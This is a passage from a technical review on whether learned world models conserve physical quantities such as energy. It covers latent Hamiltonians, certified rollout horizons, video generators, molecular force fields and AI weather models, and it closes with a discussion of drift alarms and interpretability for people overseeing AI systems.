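The networks discussed so far receive true positions and momenta. A world model trained on video learns its own coordinates, so H may no longer correspond to the physical energy. *Physically Native World Models* (2026), a position paper, proposes that a latent Hamiltonian can be interpreted as "an energy-like scalar".

 

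*LeHami* builds a Hamiltonian transition into a model trained on video, but states that nothing in the training ties the learned Hamiltonian to the physical energy.

A learned Hamiltonian H can predict motion perfectly without being the energy. For example, in suitable units, the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring trace a circle of radius r, and its energy is E = ½r². Suppose the encoder outputs Q = rx and P = rv. Since r stays constant during the motion, Q and P go round a circle at the same rate as x and v, and H = ½(Q² + P²) predicts them perfectly. But this H equals ½r⁴, which is 2E². With two separate springs, an encoder that multiplies the first spring's position and velocity by ten gives H = 100E₁ + E₂, which isn't a function of the total energy.

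In those examples H is at least conserved by the real system. A worse case can arise when the latent state has more numbers than it needs. Suppose that the encoder stores the spring's position and momentum in q₁ and p₁, always sets a second pair q₂ and p₂ to zero, and that the decoder ignores the second pair. Suppose also that training ends with

H = ½(q₁² + p₁²) + ½(q₂² + p₂²) + 0.01 q₁q₂

The predictions would be perfect without the last term, which makes the two pairs behave like two springs joined by a weak link. Each one-step prediction is almost right, and H stays exactly constant. But after about 50 oscillations, nearly all the energy has moved into the second pair, and the decoder shows a mass at rest.

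Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, therefore checks a different quantity, the decoded energy. At each step of a rollout, Wang decodes the latent state, reads off the physical position and momentum, and calculates the energy from them with the textbook formula. In the example above, the decoded energy would fall almost to zero and reveal the fault. The formula isn't used in training, but the researcher has to know it to run the check.

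### How long a rollout stays near its level set

Wang derives a lower limit on the number of steps for which a rollout stays within a distance ε of the correct level set. It depends on three measurements:

- ε₀ is the error in the decoded energy at the start.
- δ is the largest change in the decoded energy that one step can cause.
- m is the smallest slope of the energy near the level set, that is, the least by which energy changes per unit of distance.

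Changes in energy can at worst all go in the same direction, so after n steps the energy error is at most ε₀ + nδ. Near the level set, an energy error of that size corresponds to a distance of at most (ε₀ + nδ)/m. Requiring this distance to be no more than ε and solving for n gives

T = floor((mε − ε₀)/δ)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For a model with a learned decoder, Wang also subtracts an allowance for decoding errors from the top of the fraction.

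The simple spring simulator whose energy grows by 1 percent per step makes a good test. Take E = ½(x² + v²) and a correct energy of 2, so that the level set is a circle of radius 2. If ε is 0.1, the allowed band runs from radius 1.9 to 2.1. The slope of E equals the radius, so m is 1.9. The energy at the outer edge is 2.205, so one step adds at most 0.022. If the starting energy is 0.02 too high, then

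T = floor((1.9 × 0.1 − 0.02)/0.022) = 7

The simulator stays in the band for 8 steps, so the limit is close to the true value here. The limit would be far too pessimistic for a model whose energy errors partly cancel.

The guarantee depends on δ, which Wang estimates from a sample of states. The largest change in that sample can be smaller than the largest possible change, in which case the guarantee may not hold. The limit also applies only to energy. A transition that copies its input has a δ of zero and an unlimited horizon, even though it predicts that nothing moves. A long horizon is therefore useful only alongside a separate test of the predicted motion.

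### Symplectic models and learned coordinates

Wang first trained models on the true positions and momenta of a planet orbiting a star, and measured energy and angular momentum together. A model with a symplectic transition had a horizon of at least one step in all 5 training runs, compared with none of 5 for a plain network. The typical change per step was 0.069 for the symplectic models and 0.452 for the plain ones, in standardised units. (At the loosest tolerance the plain models typically reached one step too, so the count of zero must refer to a stricter one.)

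Even the symplectic horizons were short, at 1 step for a tolerance of 1 and 6 steps for a tolerance of 4. Halving the time step raised them to 3 and 14 steps, but each step covered half as much time.

In the next experiments, an encoder learned its own coordinates from simple observations other than images. Wang compared the plain and symplectic transitions with a "soft invariant", a small network C that reads the latent state and outputs one number. Training penalises changes in C along real trajectories and along the model's own rollouts, and a further term stops C from becoming the same everywhere. These were the average horizons, in steps, at a tolerance of 1:

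| System | Plain | Symplectic | Soft invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 22.2 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
| Particle in a valley with two dips | 13.9 | 11.2 | 31.9 |

The soft invariant lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 on the pendulum and 2.3 on the particle. The symplectic transition and SympNet, a second symplectic design, both lost their advantage. On a simple spring, all the methods performed about equally. Wang suggests that a soft invariant helps more as the motion becomes less linear, but three systems are weak evidence for a trend. On both the pendulum and the particle, the soft invariant beat the plain model in 7 of 8 training runs. If the two methods were equally good, the soft invariant would win at least 7 of 8 runs about 4 percent of the time on each system.

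Wang's explanation is that a symplectic transition restricts the form of the motion but doesn't determine which quantity stays constant. The leaking spring shows how this can happen. Wang's own example is the orbit models with learned coordinates, where the symplectic transition changed its internal H by only 0.034 per step, but H didn't match the true invariants. This example doesn't clearly demonstrate the point, because the encoder and decoder in those models couldn't reproduce the orbit's energy accurately even before the rollout.

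The soft invariant, C, is also relevant to searching world models because training searches for it without energy labels. On the pendulum, C predicted the true energy with an average R² of 0.98 over ten training runs, while shuffled and random controls scored about zero. This supports Bao's finding that such a search can recover energy from learned coordinates. However, training can also reshape the latent state to make C easier to find, which a search of a frozen network can't do.

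### Why a monotone match is not enough

A researcher who finds an internal invariant C can compare it with the decoded energy by fitting a function g that converts one into the other. Suppose that g(C) is never wrong by more than η, that C changes by at most δ_C per step, and that the slope of g is at most L. Converting from energy to C at the start and back again at the end can add an error of η each time. In between, n steps change g(C) by at most Lnδ_C. The decoded energy therefore changes by at most

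2η + Lnδ_C

which gives a horizon of floor((mε − 2η)/(Lδ_C)).

The slope of g needs an upper limit. If g always rises with C, then C ranks the swings correctly by energy, but g can still be very steep in places. Two swings might have C values of 0.50 and 0.51 and energies of 1 and 2 joules, so a drift of 0.01 in C could double the energy. If mε is 0.2, η is 0.01 and δ_C is 0.01, a maximum slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 30 steps, while a maximum slope of 100 gives none. The slope also needs a lower limit above zero. If g were flat somewhere, C could change there without any change in energy, so C would no longer correspond to energy one to one.

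On the pendulum, Wang fitted a smooth curve with slopes between about 0.24 and 0.61. It had an R² of 0.984 on held-out data and gave an average horizon of 5.1 steps, although the horizon was zero in two of the eight training runs. A curve required only to be increasing had an R² of 0.946, but its slope was about 100 in places and its average horizon was zero.

A straight line had an R² of 0.950 and an average horizon of 10.1 steps, twice the curve's horizon. Wang prefers the curve because it fits better, but the η term in the formula already accounts for a poor fit. The results support limiting the slope more clearly than they support using a curve.

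Fitting g requires true energies, so the guarantee still depends on labels. When the energy formula and a good decoder are available, measuring the decoded energy directly is simpler and gave longer horizons. The alignment argument is useful for determining how closely an invariant must match the energy to be used in its place.

### Pixels and close approaches

On pendulum images, the soft invariant gave a longer horizon than the plain model in 8 of 10 training runs at a tolerance of 2. The horizons were between 0 and 3 steps. Wang excluded the states where decoding was least stable, up to 2.3 percent of a run's sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover rollouts that enter those states.

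A tolerance of 2 may also be very loose. In units where the pendulum's mass, length and gravity are all 1, every back-and-forth swing passes within 2 units of the resting point. If Wang's units are similar, the allowed band would include the pendulum hanging still, where the slope of the energy is zero and the formula for T no longer works. The comparison between the two models is still informative, but the horizons themselves would mean little.

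The orbit models failed completely once they had to learn their own coordinates. The energy of an orbiting planet includes a term proportional to −1/r, where r is its distance from the star. The slope of that term is proportional to 1/r², so a position error changes the energy more when the planet is close to the star. At a distance of 1, an error of 0.01 changes 1/r by about 0.01, but at a distance of 0.2, it changes 1/r by about 0.25. Wang found that the errors were concentrated near the closest approach to the star. Quadrupling the size of the latent state reduced them by less than a fifth. Expressing the two invariants in other forms helped more but still left a horizon of zero. A model with a fairly accurate latent state can therefore still fail this test, because the energy is very sensitive to position.

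### How much structure a stable rollout needs

Conserving a quantity isn't enough by itself to keep a long rollout stable. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) tested which assumptions keep rollouts stable. They simulated charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a two-dimensional grid, and shallow water. They built the general form of the motion into their models, including which variables interact and where friction can act. The models learned the energy function and the strength of the friction from data. After training on episodes of 200 or 500 steps, the models made rollouts of 50,000 steps.

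In the cavity, stability required two assumptions beyond a conserved energy. One was that the learned energy is confining, meaning that its level sets don't extend to infinity. The energy ½(p² − q²) isn't confining, because it has the same value at q = 1, p = 0 as at q ≈ 10.05, p = 10. A rollout can therefore conserve it exactly while q and p grow without bound. Without this assumption, the cavity model fitted its training data well but diverged in the long rollout.

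The other assumption was that the force on a particle and the particle's effect on the electromagnetic field both come from one interaction energy, as they do in the real system, so any energy the particles lose goes to the field, and vice versa. A control model learned the two effects separately, and the small mismatch between them added energy on every cycle. The control model stayed bounded in only 1 of 5 training runs, compared with all 5 for the full model and none for an unstructured network of similar size.

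The evaluation rightly used the true energy of the predicted states. For the full model, this energy was typically off by no more than about 1 percent, but in the worst episodes it was off by 5 to 12 percent, so a rollout can remain bounded without being accurate.

The same models could also learn whether energy was conserved. One set of weights, given only the condition each episode came from, estimated a friction rate of 0.00001 for the frictionless cavity and 0.481 for one with a true rate of 0.5. Some of this training compared energies computed with the true formula, so the models didn't learn the distinction from motion alone, although a version trained without those energies also recovered it.

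Friction can also affect a learned energy differently from a physical one. The models represent friction by shrinking certain variables towards zero, which always reduces an energy proportional to their squares but can increase the learned energy. For instance, the function x² + 2 tanh x + 2 is confining, yet it increases as x shrinks from −0.5 towards zero. A researcher who watched only the learned energy could conclude that friction was adding energy to the system.

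All these models received physical states rather than images. Symplectic structure kept the orbits stable over 50,000 steps in the same setting, but it may not do so for a model that learns its own coordinates. *LeHami* learns its coordinates from images, and its symplectic transition prevents different latent states from merging during a rollout. But LeWM, which has a richer encoder and no symplectic structure, predicted more accurately on four of five test systems.

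### When to call a discovered invariant energy

A search of a trained network starts with less information than any of these models, because the latent numbers aren't labeled as positions or momenta. Even if the quantity it finds tracks the true energy on real videos, it may stop doing so once the model runs on its own predictions.

Bao's polynomial is a good test case for this. The missing measurement is the pendulum's energy in the decoded frames, in rollouts with and without the correction. If the polynomial stayed constant while the decoded energy drifted, it would be wrong to call the polynomial "energy", despite its correlation of about 0.97 on real videos.

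Running the same search on a *LeHami* model of a frictionless pendulum would test whether the search works, because the model's transition nearly conserves a known internal H, and a working search should return some function of it. Where H and the decoded energy differ, comparing the result with both would also show whether the search finds the model's invariant or the physical one.

For an unfamiliar system, researchers have no energy formula to apply to the decoded state. Until they relate the discovered function to quantities they can measure in the decoded output, such as speed and height, they can at most call it "a quantity that this model conserves", and even that requires checking that the model does conserve it.

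## Whether models' predictions obey conservation laws

Wang's check of the decoded energy needs only a model's output and the energy formula, so it also works on models whose latent states nobody has examined. Researchers have run similar checks on simulated pendulums, generated videos, molecules and weather forecasts.

### A small error and a huge ratio

Bukowski and colleagues, whose search network missed the pendulum's energy, also trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction step by step. Theirs predicts how a system's state will change over the next 0.005 seconds. They calculated the energy along each rollout and compared its standard deviation with that of the true motion:

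| System | Mean squared error of the rollout | Energy variation, true motion | Energy variation, rollout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The small errors and the huge ratios are compatible. A mean squared error of 0.00034 means the pendulum's angle and velocity are typically wrong by about 0.018, if the error is in physical units. At 2 radians per second, a velocity error of that size changes the energy by about 0.04 joules, so a variation of 0.023 is unsurprising. The true energy doesn't vary, and the 0.00000063 is probably rounding error. Storing the true motion with more digits would make the ratio larger without any change to the model.

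The invariance ratio is more informative. The pendulums' energies range from −9.8 to 4.5 joules, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 if the starting states are evenly spread, so the ratio for the rollouts is about 0.00005, very close to perfect conservation. But the recordings last only one second, or about half a swing. If the rollouts are equally short and the variation comes from a steady drift, the energy changes by 0.08 joules per second, or nearly 5 joules in a minute.

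The diffusion model also had help. After each step, Bukowski and colleagues moved the state towards its starting level set, using the same kind of correction as Bao but with a separately learned energy function. They take the remaining variation as evidence that this guidance is too weak. Another possibility is that the learned energy function is slightly wrong. Its R² with the true energy is at least 0.9999, which still allows typical errors of up to 0.03 joules, so a rollout could stay exactly on a learned level set and show all the variation they measured. Plotting both energies along the same rollouts would settle this. (They trained each model only once.)

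*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of world model on simulated physics. Each received 10 true states and predicted the next 90. For an object moving in a circle, the mean squared error was 0.82 for DreamerV3's recurrent design, 0.98 for a transformer, 0.018 for a diffusion model and 0.0012 for MoSim, which learns equations of motion. MoSim's error started small but grew exponentially in longer rollouts.

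The benchmark includes an elastic collision and a bouncing ball specifically to test energy conservation, but the paper reports only prediction errors. These don't measure energy conservation, because a predicted pendulum that is half a swing late has a large error but exactly the right energy. The models output positions and velocities, so the energies would be easy to calculate.

### Generated balls that roll too high

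A video doesn't show an object's mass, and calculating the object's speed requires the scale and frame rate, which may be unknown. Comparing heights avoids these problems, because a ball released from rest can't roll over anything higher than its starting point, whatever its mass and however strong gravity is.

In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this limit to test nine video generators. They supplied a first frame showing a ball on a track with a hump, and a prompt that said only that the ball moves under gravity. The ball cleared 43 of the 49 humps that were higher than its release point. The sample is small for nine models, and Wan 2.2 alone produced four of the six videos in which the ball correctly failed to cross. Still, clearing a hump higher than the release point is a clear violation of energy conservation.

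They also measured the ball's speed on wavy tracks. With energy conserved, speed depends on the total drop so far, so the ball moves fastest at the bottom of each dip. In eight of the nine models it moved fastest 15° to 41° of a wave earlier, closer to the steepest part of the slope. An equation with a fading memory reproduces this:

dv/dt = −g h′(s) − b(v − v_c)

Here h′(s) is the slope of the track at position s, v_c is a cruising speed, and b is the rate at which the ball returns to that speed. If b is zero, the ball conserves energy. On one set of tracks, the fitted values of b ranged from 2 to 12 per second, so the effect of an earlier slope mostly fades within half a second. Such a ball can climb to any height, because its speed soon stops depending on how far it has fallen.

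Gravity also appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in 3-second clips than in 8-second clips of the same scene. If a generator stretched the same fall to fill either clip, the factor would be (8/3)², or 7.1. Kinetic energy calculated from a generated object's speed would therefore depend on the clip length the user requested.

Comparisons within one video avoid this dependence. *GAUGE* (2026) describes such a measurement for a Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls in which one ball strikes the row and another flies out at the far end. A ball that falls from height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), so for equal masses

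outgoing momentum / incoming momentum = √(h_out / h_in)

and gravity cancels. If the first ball starts 13.3 cm up and the last one rises 10 cm, the ratio is 0.87. A ratio above 1 means that the generated cradle has gained energy.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, compared pairs of objects in the same scene, such as two pendulums of different lengths. For most of the tests, they calculated two numbers, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal, and scored the video with

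1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

None of six generators scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored about 0.8 on a standard benchmark of visual quality. If the score came from a single comparison, 0.42 would mean that one number was nearly four times the other. But most of the tests behind the overall score concern laws other than conservation laws, such as how a pendulum's period depends on its length, and the momentum test checks only which of two blocks slides further.

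In *PVBench* (2026), six generators did worse on mechanics and conservation than on geometry and general motion. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests eight generators on 40 tasks, including momentum in collisions and mass in melting ice. It separates videos that fail from videos that are too unclear to measure. Otherwise, a ball that vanishes halfway through a clip could count as a violation of momentum conservation.

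### Forces that do net work around a loop

Chemists use neural networks to simulate molecules. At each step, the network computes the force on each atom from the positions of all the atoms, and a standard program uses these forces to move the atoms slightly. A conservative network predicts the potential energy V and calculates each force as −∂V/∂r, where r is the atom's position. A direct network predicts the forces themselves, which avoids the derivative and makes each step two to three times faster.

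Forces that come from a potential energy do no net work when the atoms move around and return to where they started. Direct forces have no such guarantee. Suppose a particle of mass 1 is on a spring that pulls it towards the centre of a plane, and a network predicts the force as

f = (−x, −y) + c(−y, x)

The first part is the true force, and the second is a small error that pushes the particle sideways. On a circular path of radius r, the error adds 2πcr² of energy per turn to a particle whose energy is r². With c = 0.004, the energy grows by 2.5 percent per turn and doubles in about 28 turns. A particle circling the other way loses energy at the same rate. Motion that mixes the two directions eventually gains energy, because the component that gains energy grows while the other shrinks.

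Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured errors of this kind. They calculated how the force on each atom changes when each of the others moves, which gives a matrix J. If the forces come from a potential energy, J is symmetric. Their measure of the violation is

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

which is 0 for conservative forces. For the spring above, λ is almost exactly c. For a direct network that they trained on liquid water, λ was 0.004, and for ORB, a general-purpose direct network, it was 0.015.

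They then simulated water without any heat exchange, so its total energy should have stayed constant. With the direct network, the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At that rate, water would go from room temperature to boiling in about 10 picoseconds, and useful simulations often last a thousand picoseconds or more. ORB, which hadn't been trained on this dataset, heated the water ten times faster. With the conservative version of their network, the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value. The direct version's force errors were about 30 percent larger, but that difference isn't enough to predict that only its simulation would boil.

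Chemists often control the temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately stopped the heating, but it also slowed the water's diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the speed advantage of direct forces. A thermostat that rescaled all the velocities together kept the average temperature nearly right, but left an error that can't be detected from the total kinetic energy alone. With ORB, the average temperature was only 1 degree too high, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

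As a fix, Bigi and colleagues recommend a network that can predict both direct and conservative forces. The simulation uses direct forces at every step and corrects them with conservative forces at every eighth step. Its results were practically indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and it ran about 20 percent slower than a simulation using direct forces alone.

Deriving the forces from an energy doesn't guarantee conservation either. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports energy drift in a network that derived forces this way but considered only a list of each atom's nearest neighbours. The predicted energy changed abruptly whenever one neighbour replaced another on the list. A smooth version of the list removed the drift. The conservative model in *EquiFiLM* (2026) gained at most 0.010 millielectronvolts per atom in 1.5 picoseconds. The direct water network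 gained more than a hundred times as much in kinetic energy alone, though the two simulated different materials.

Some researchers still see a use for direct forces. *ADAPT* (2025) points to cases where a direct model was accurate enough to be usable, and the review *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) says that the choice depends on the application. For example, direct forces may be good enough for finding some stable structures when no long simulation is involved. To choose among models, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, suggest first excluding those that fail a test of energy conservation. Among the models that passed, test error was a better guide to how well a model predicted the properties of real materials.

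The result of a conservation test depends on which energy it uses, as a case in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) shows. Two models of a pair of atoms predict identical forces. Model A's energy is slightly wrong but matches the forces, and it gets a perfect score of 1.00 on the certification test. Model B scores 0.43, with an energy that is exactly right but doesn't match the forces. Because atoms move according to the forces, both models would produce the same motion, which conserves A's energy. A researcher who tracked only B's energy would wrongly conclude that the simulation has no conserved energy.

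### Air and energy in weather models

AI weather models are probably the most widely used world models of a physical system. A typical one predicts the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, then repeats the step until the forecast covers ten days or more. The total mass of dry air is very nearly constant, so it should stay that way in the forecast. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so the test for each is whether the change in the total equals the amount that entered minus the amount that left.

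In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the FuXi model. One version corrects its output after every step by rescaling the humidity to keep the mass of dry air at its starting value, then the rainfall to balance the water, and then the temperature to balance the energy.

The uncorrected version's energy budget was out by about 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. The correction reduced this to about 10⁹ watts, and it cut the error in dry air by 80 to 95 percent. It also improved the forecasts, mostly from the fourth day on, and removed much of the drizzle that the uncorrected model wrongly predicted in dry regions. The main cost was in training, where each pass through the data took about 60 minutes instead of 50. (The correction multiplies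 the temperature by the same factor everywhere, so it fixes the total energy without ensuring that the energy is in the right place.)

The uncorrected model's errors were about as large as those in its training data. Like most AI weather models, FuXi learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Each new batch of observations adjusts the reconstruction, which can add or remove air and energy. A network that learned ERA5 perfectly would therefore break the conservation laws too. But the uncorrected FuXi also had an error of its own. On average over two years of forecasts, its total dry air fell for the first three days and then rose until day 15.

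Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, compared three AI models with HRES, a conventional forecasting system that solves physical equations. The table gives average drifts over ten-day forecasts, in percent per day. The water vapour and energy drifts are relative to the trend in ERA5.

| Model | Dry air | Water vapour | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
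| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | −0.018 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | −0.002 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | +0.003 |

The energy drifts look tiny because the atmosphere contains so much heat. Pangu-Weather's drift of 0.018 percent per day is about 5 watts per square metre, slightly more than the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. GraphCast's energy drifted less than HRES's, so a small drift doesn't show that a model contains the physical equations.

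NeuralGCM, which combines a network with a physical solver, did best overall but costs about six times as much to train as GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Its dry-air figure is less impressive than it looks, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated the mass using surface pressures from ERA5 rather than from NeuralGCM's forecast, and surface pressure determines nearly all of the result.

Drift can be far larger. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) introduces STRATA, a high-resolution model with no conservation built in. In one 24-hour STRATA forecast, dry air increased by 0.51 percent, water vapour by 4.8 percent and energy by 0.76 percent. In a physical model, water vapour increased by 0.3 percent over the same day, while dry air and energy changed by 0.01 percent or less.

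MOSAIC, the model in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026), is at the other extreme. The average sea-level pressure in its forecasts, a rough measure of the mass of air, changed by only 0.009 percent in ten days. That figure is an average over more than 34,000 forecasts, so gains in some cancel losses in others. At day five, the spread between forecasts was nearly three times the average drift.

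Some newer fixes need no retraining. *WIND* (2026) held the mass of dry air constant through a four-year rollout by steering the model as it ran, with no loss of short-term accuracy. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) corrects released models without changing their weights. One correction restores the balance between pressure and the weight of the air.

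### The features inside GraphCast

GraphCast is also one of the few weather models whose internal states researchers have examined in detail. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer halfway through the model. Training the autoencoder, like searching for invariants, requires no labels. The layer has 512 numbers for each of the 40,962 points of GraphCast's internal grid, and the autoencoder approximates them as a weighted sum of at most 32 features from a learned dictionary of 4,096, plus a fixed offset.

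They found features that track tropical cyclones, bands of heavy rain, the time of day and the seasons. Two features track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not an input to GraphCast. They reported no feature for a conserved quantity. A follow-up, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), compares the features with physical measurements of cyclones rather than with global totals.

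The method is poorly suited to finding conserved quantities, so this doesn't show that GraphCast lacks them. Each feature describes a single grid point, but the total mass of air is a sum over the whole planet. The autoencoder also favours features that are active only in some places and at some times. GraphCast learned from the history of one planet, whose dry air has hardly changed in mass, and the autoencoder's fixed offset could absorb any quantity that is the same in every example. A search based on the invariance ratio would miss such a quantity too.

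They used conservation to check GraphCast's output. When they made the strongest cyclone feature more or less active during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, the predicted storm became stronger or weaker. After moderate changes, the forecasts still roughly satisfied mass continuity, the rule that air flowing into a region must also flow out, and the winds still matched the pressure around the storm. With the largest increase, the storm grew without limit. The result suggests that later layers adjust the rest of the forecast to fit a stronger storm, but it doesn't show that any layer computes a conserved mass.

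### What the output reveals about the inside

A violation in the output doesn't show which part of a model caused it. The encoder may have lost the quantity, the quantity may have drifted in the transition, or the decoder may have produced the wrong image from a correct latent state. Bao's DreamerV3 networks encoded the pendulum's energy while following real video, but the energy still drifted in rollouts, so a search for conserved quantities could succeed on a model that fails every output test.

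A model's predictions can conserve energy even if the model hasn't learned the conservation law. If every training video shows a pendulum swinging with 4.9 joules of energy, a network could learn that one cycle and repeat it forever at constant energy, with no way to represent any other value. If the pendulum were then started at 8 joules and its predicted energy fell to 4.9 joules, the network would have learned a typical value instead of a conservation law.

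In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) give an example of correct motion without an obvious internal state behind it. They trained transformers to predict a simple world in which two discs move at constant velocity. Probes read the discs' positions and velocities well, but editing the network's activations along the probes' directions didn't move a disc properly in the next frame. Their analysis suggests that the network shifts its recent frames and refines the result into the next one. This could keep a disc's velocity constant without the network storing velocity as a separate quantity. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that video generators predicted physics accurately within their training range and poorly outside it.

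*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tested eight weather models over two simulated years. FourCastNet's predictions grew without limit after about 10 days, and GraphCast's did so after about a year. Pangu-Weather's predictions stayed bounded but lost the seasonal cycle and settled into an unchanging state. Aurora produced realistic surface weather throughout.

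They then gave Aurora the real atmosphere of 1 January but set the date to 1 June. Within days, its forecast had moved to June weather. Aurora even recovered realistic weather after they replaced the starting atmosphere with a picture of a cat.

This kind of stability is almost the opposite of conservation, because a model that conserves a quantity keeps whatever amount it starts with, even if that amount is wrong. Aurora appears to pull unusual states back towards typical ones, much as friction brings a pendulum to rest at the same point wherever it starts. The typical state changes with the date, but differences between starting states for the same date fade. A search of such a model might correctly find no conserved quantity, even if its forecasts always contained the right amount of air.

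To distinguish the two kinds of model, a researcher could add 1 percent to the dry air in the starting state, spread evenly over the globe, and track the total through the forecast. A model that conserves mass would keep the extra air, while one that has learned the usual amount would gradually remove it. The corrected FuXi would make a good control because its correction holds the total at its starting value.

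## What a search result would tell people who oversee AI systems

A conserved quantity found in the world model of a robot or forecasting system might help someone decide whether the system is safe to rely on. It might be evidence that the model has learned how its environment works, an alarm if its value starts to drift while the system is running, or an important variable that nobody had thought to label.

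### Evidence that a model will generalise

A model can conserve a quantity exactly, everywhere, and still be wrong outside its training range. Finding a conserved quantity therefore doesn't show that the model has learned the law behind its training data or that it will keep working in new conditions.

Take the 1 kg pendulum on a 1 m rod, and suppose a model sees only swings of up to 10°. It might learn the textbook approximation for small swings, dω/dt = −gθ, which exactly conserves

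½ω² + ½gθ²

On the training swings, the second term differs from the true potential energy by less than 0.3 percent, so a search would return something that looks just like energy. If the pendulum is released from 120°, the model still conserves its quantity perfectly but predicts that each full swing takes 2.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Checking that the model conserves the quantity in new conditions wouldn't reveal this error. It would show up in a comparison with recordings of real swings, but anyone who has those recordings can test generalisation directly, without a search.

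A search also can't show whether the model relies on the quantity found. Liao and Cao point out that all twelve of their shortcut-task models, including the six that failed out of distribution, would have passed an audit based on probes. They would probably have passed a search for constancy too, because it also detects only that a quantity is present.

The search is more useful for designing tests. If it returns a quantity that tracks the energy of a crane's swinging load, testers can start the model at energies outside the training range instead of trying new conditions at random.

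### An alarm for imagined plans

An agent that plans with a world model chooses actions from rollouts, and it can't compare a rollout with reality until after it has acted. But anyone with access to the latent states can use the rollout alone to calculate how much an invariant drifts. A planner could discard rollouts in which the invariant drifts too far, or cut them short.

Bao's pendulum results suggest roughly how well a drift alarm would work. Accumulated drift accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in rollout error (R² = 0.187), a correlation of 0.43. If drift and error both follow bell curves, an alarm that flags the tenth of rollouts with the most drift would catch about 28 percent of the worst tenth, and about seven in ten of its alarms would be false. Flagging rollouts at random would catch 10 percent, so the alarm is somewhat informative, but it would be a poor basis for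 a safety decision on its own.

Bao also measured this at the horizon where drift predicted best, so at other horizons the alarm would do worse.

Bao compared drift with elapsed time, which is an easy baseline to beat. Bao didn't try a harder baseline, the disagreement between several separately trained models given the same starting point. A certified horizon would give a guarantee instead of a correlation, but calculating one requires the energy formula.

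The alarm also misses any error that doesn't change the invariant, such as an obstacle disappearing during a rollout. It conflicts with Bao's correction too, because a full-strength correction holds the quantity at its starting value, so the drift is zero even when the rollout has gone wrong in some other way. An overseer who wanted to use both would have to monitor the size of the corrections.

Drift means something different while real frames are arriving. If a quantity has stayed constant for months and then begins to fall, the machine may have changed, perhaps because a worn bearing has added friction, or the encoder may be receiving images unlike those it was trained on. The drift alone can't show which has happened.

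### Variables that nobody labelled

The most ambitious hope comes from Thane Ruthenis, who argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that reading an advanced AI's world model would be enough to make the AI pursue what people intend. He imagines tools that can reveal and edit everything in the world model but nothing of the AI's plans or values. He says people care about abstract things, whereas an AI can easily learn to pursue something shallow that its sensors measure. With these tools, developers could find the concept they want in the world model and aim at it, either by retraining the AI or by keeping only the world model and building a new decision-maker on top.

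Ruthenis expects a world model to be readable for two reasons. First, under the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners settle on the same concepts. Second, many parts of an AI must draw on its world model, so the model should store its concepts in a consistent format, and researchers who worked out that format could read everything at once. Following Wentworth, he suggests looking for probability distributions over deterministic constraints on the environment. Conserved quantities are about the simplest constraints of this kind, as in the Telephone Theorem.

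Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models was mixed. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. A model with a single store of facts about Rome would have done both. He suspects that models of the time weren't capable enough to need a unified world model, or that they had one and researchers had failed to find it.

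One reader objected that a world model divides up the same world in many ways, so several internal variables might roughly match a human concept, and training might leave out other concepts. Ruthenis accepted that "human values" could be that muddled, but expected more concrete targets, such as doing what an instruction means, to be better defined. Another reader expected to find the concept of a chair in a world model, but not human values. A third noted that even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that the AI has learned faithfully and that people can understand. A more optimistic commenter pointed out that sentiment (whether a text is happy or sad) is easy to find even in tiny language models and directly indicates how well a situation suits people.

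A search for constancy could supply only a small part of what Ruthenis wants, because most concepts, such as "tree" or "danger", aren't constant quantities. Another difficulty, raised by the remark about sentiment, is that the feature easiest to find may not be the one the researcher wanted. This has happened repeatedly in language models.

### A search for truth

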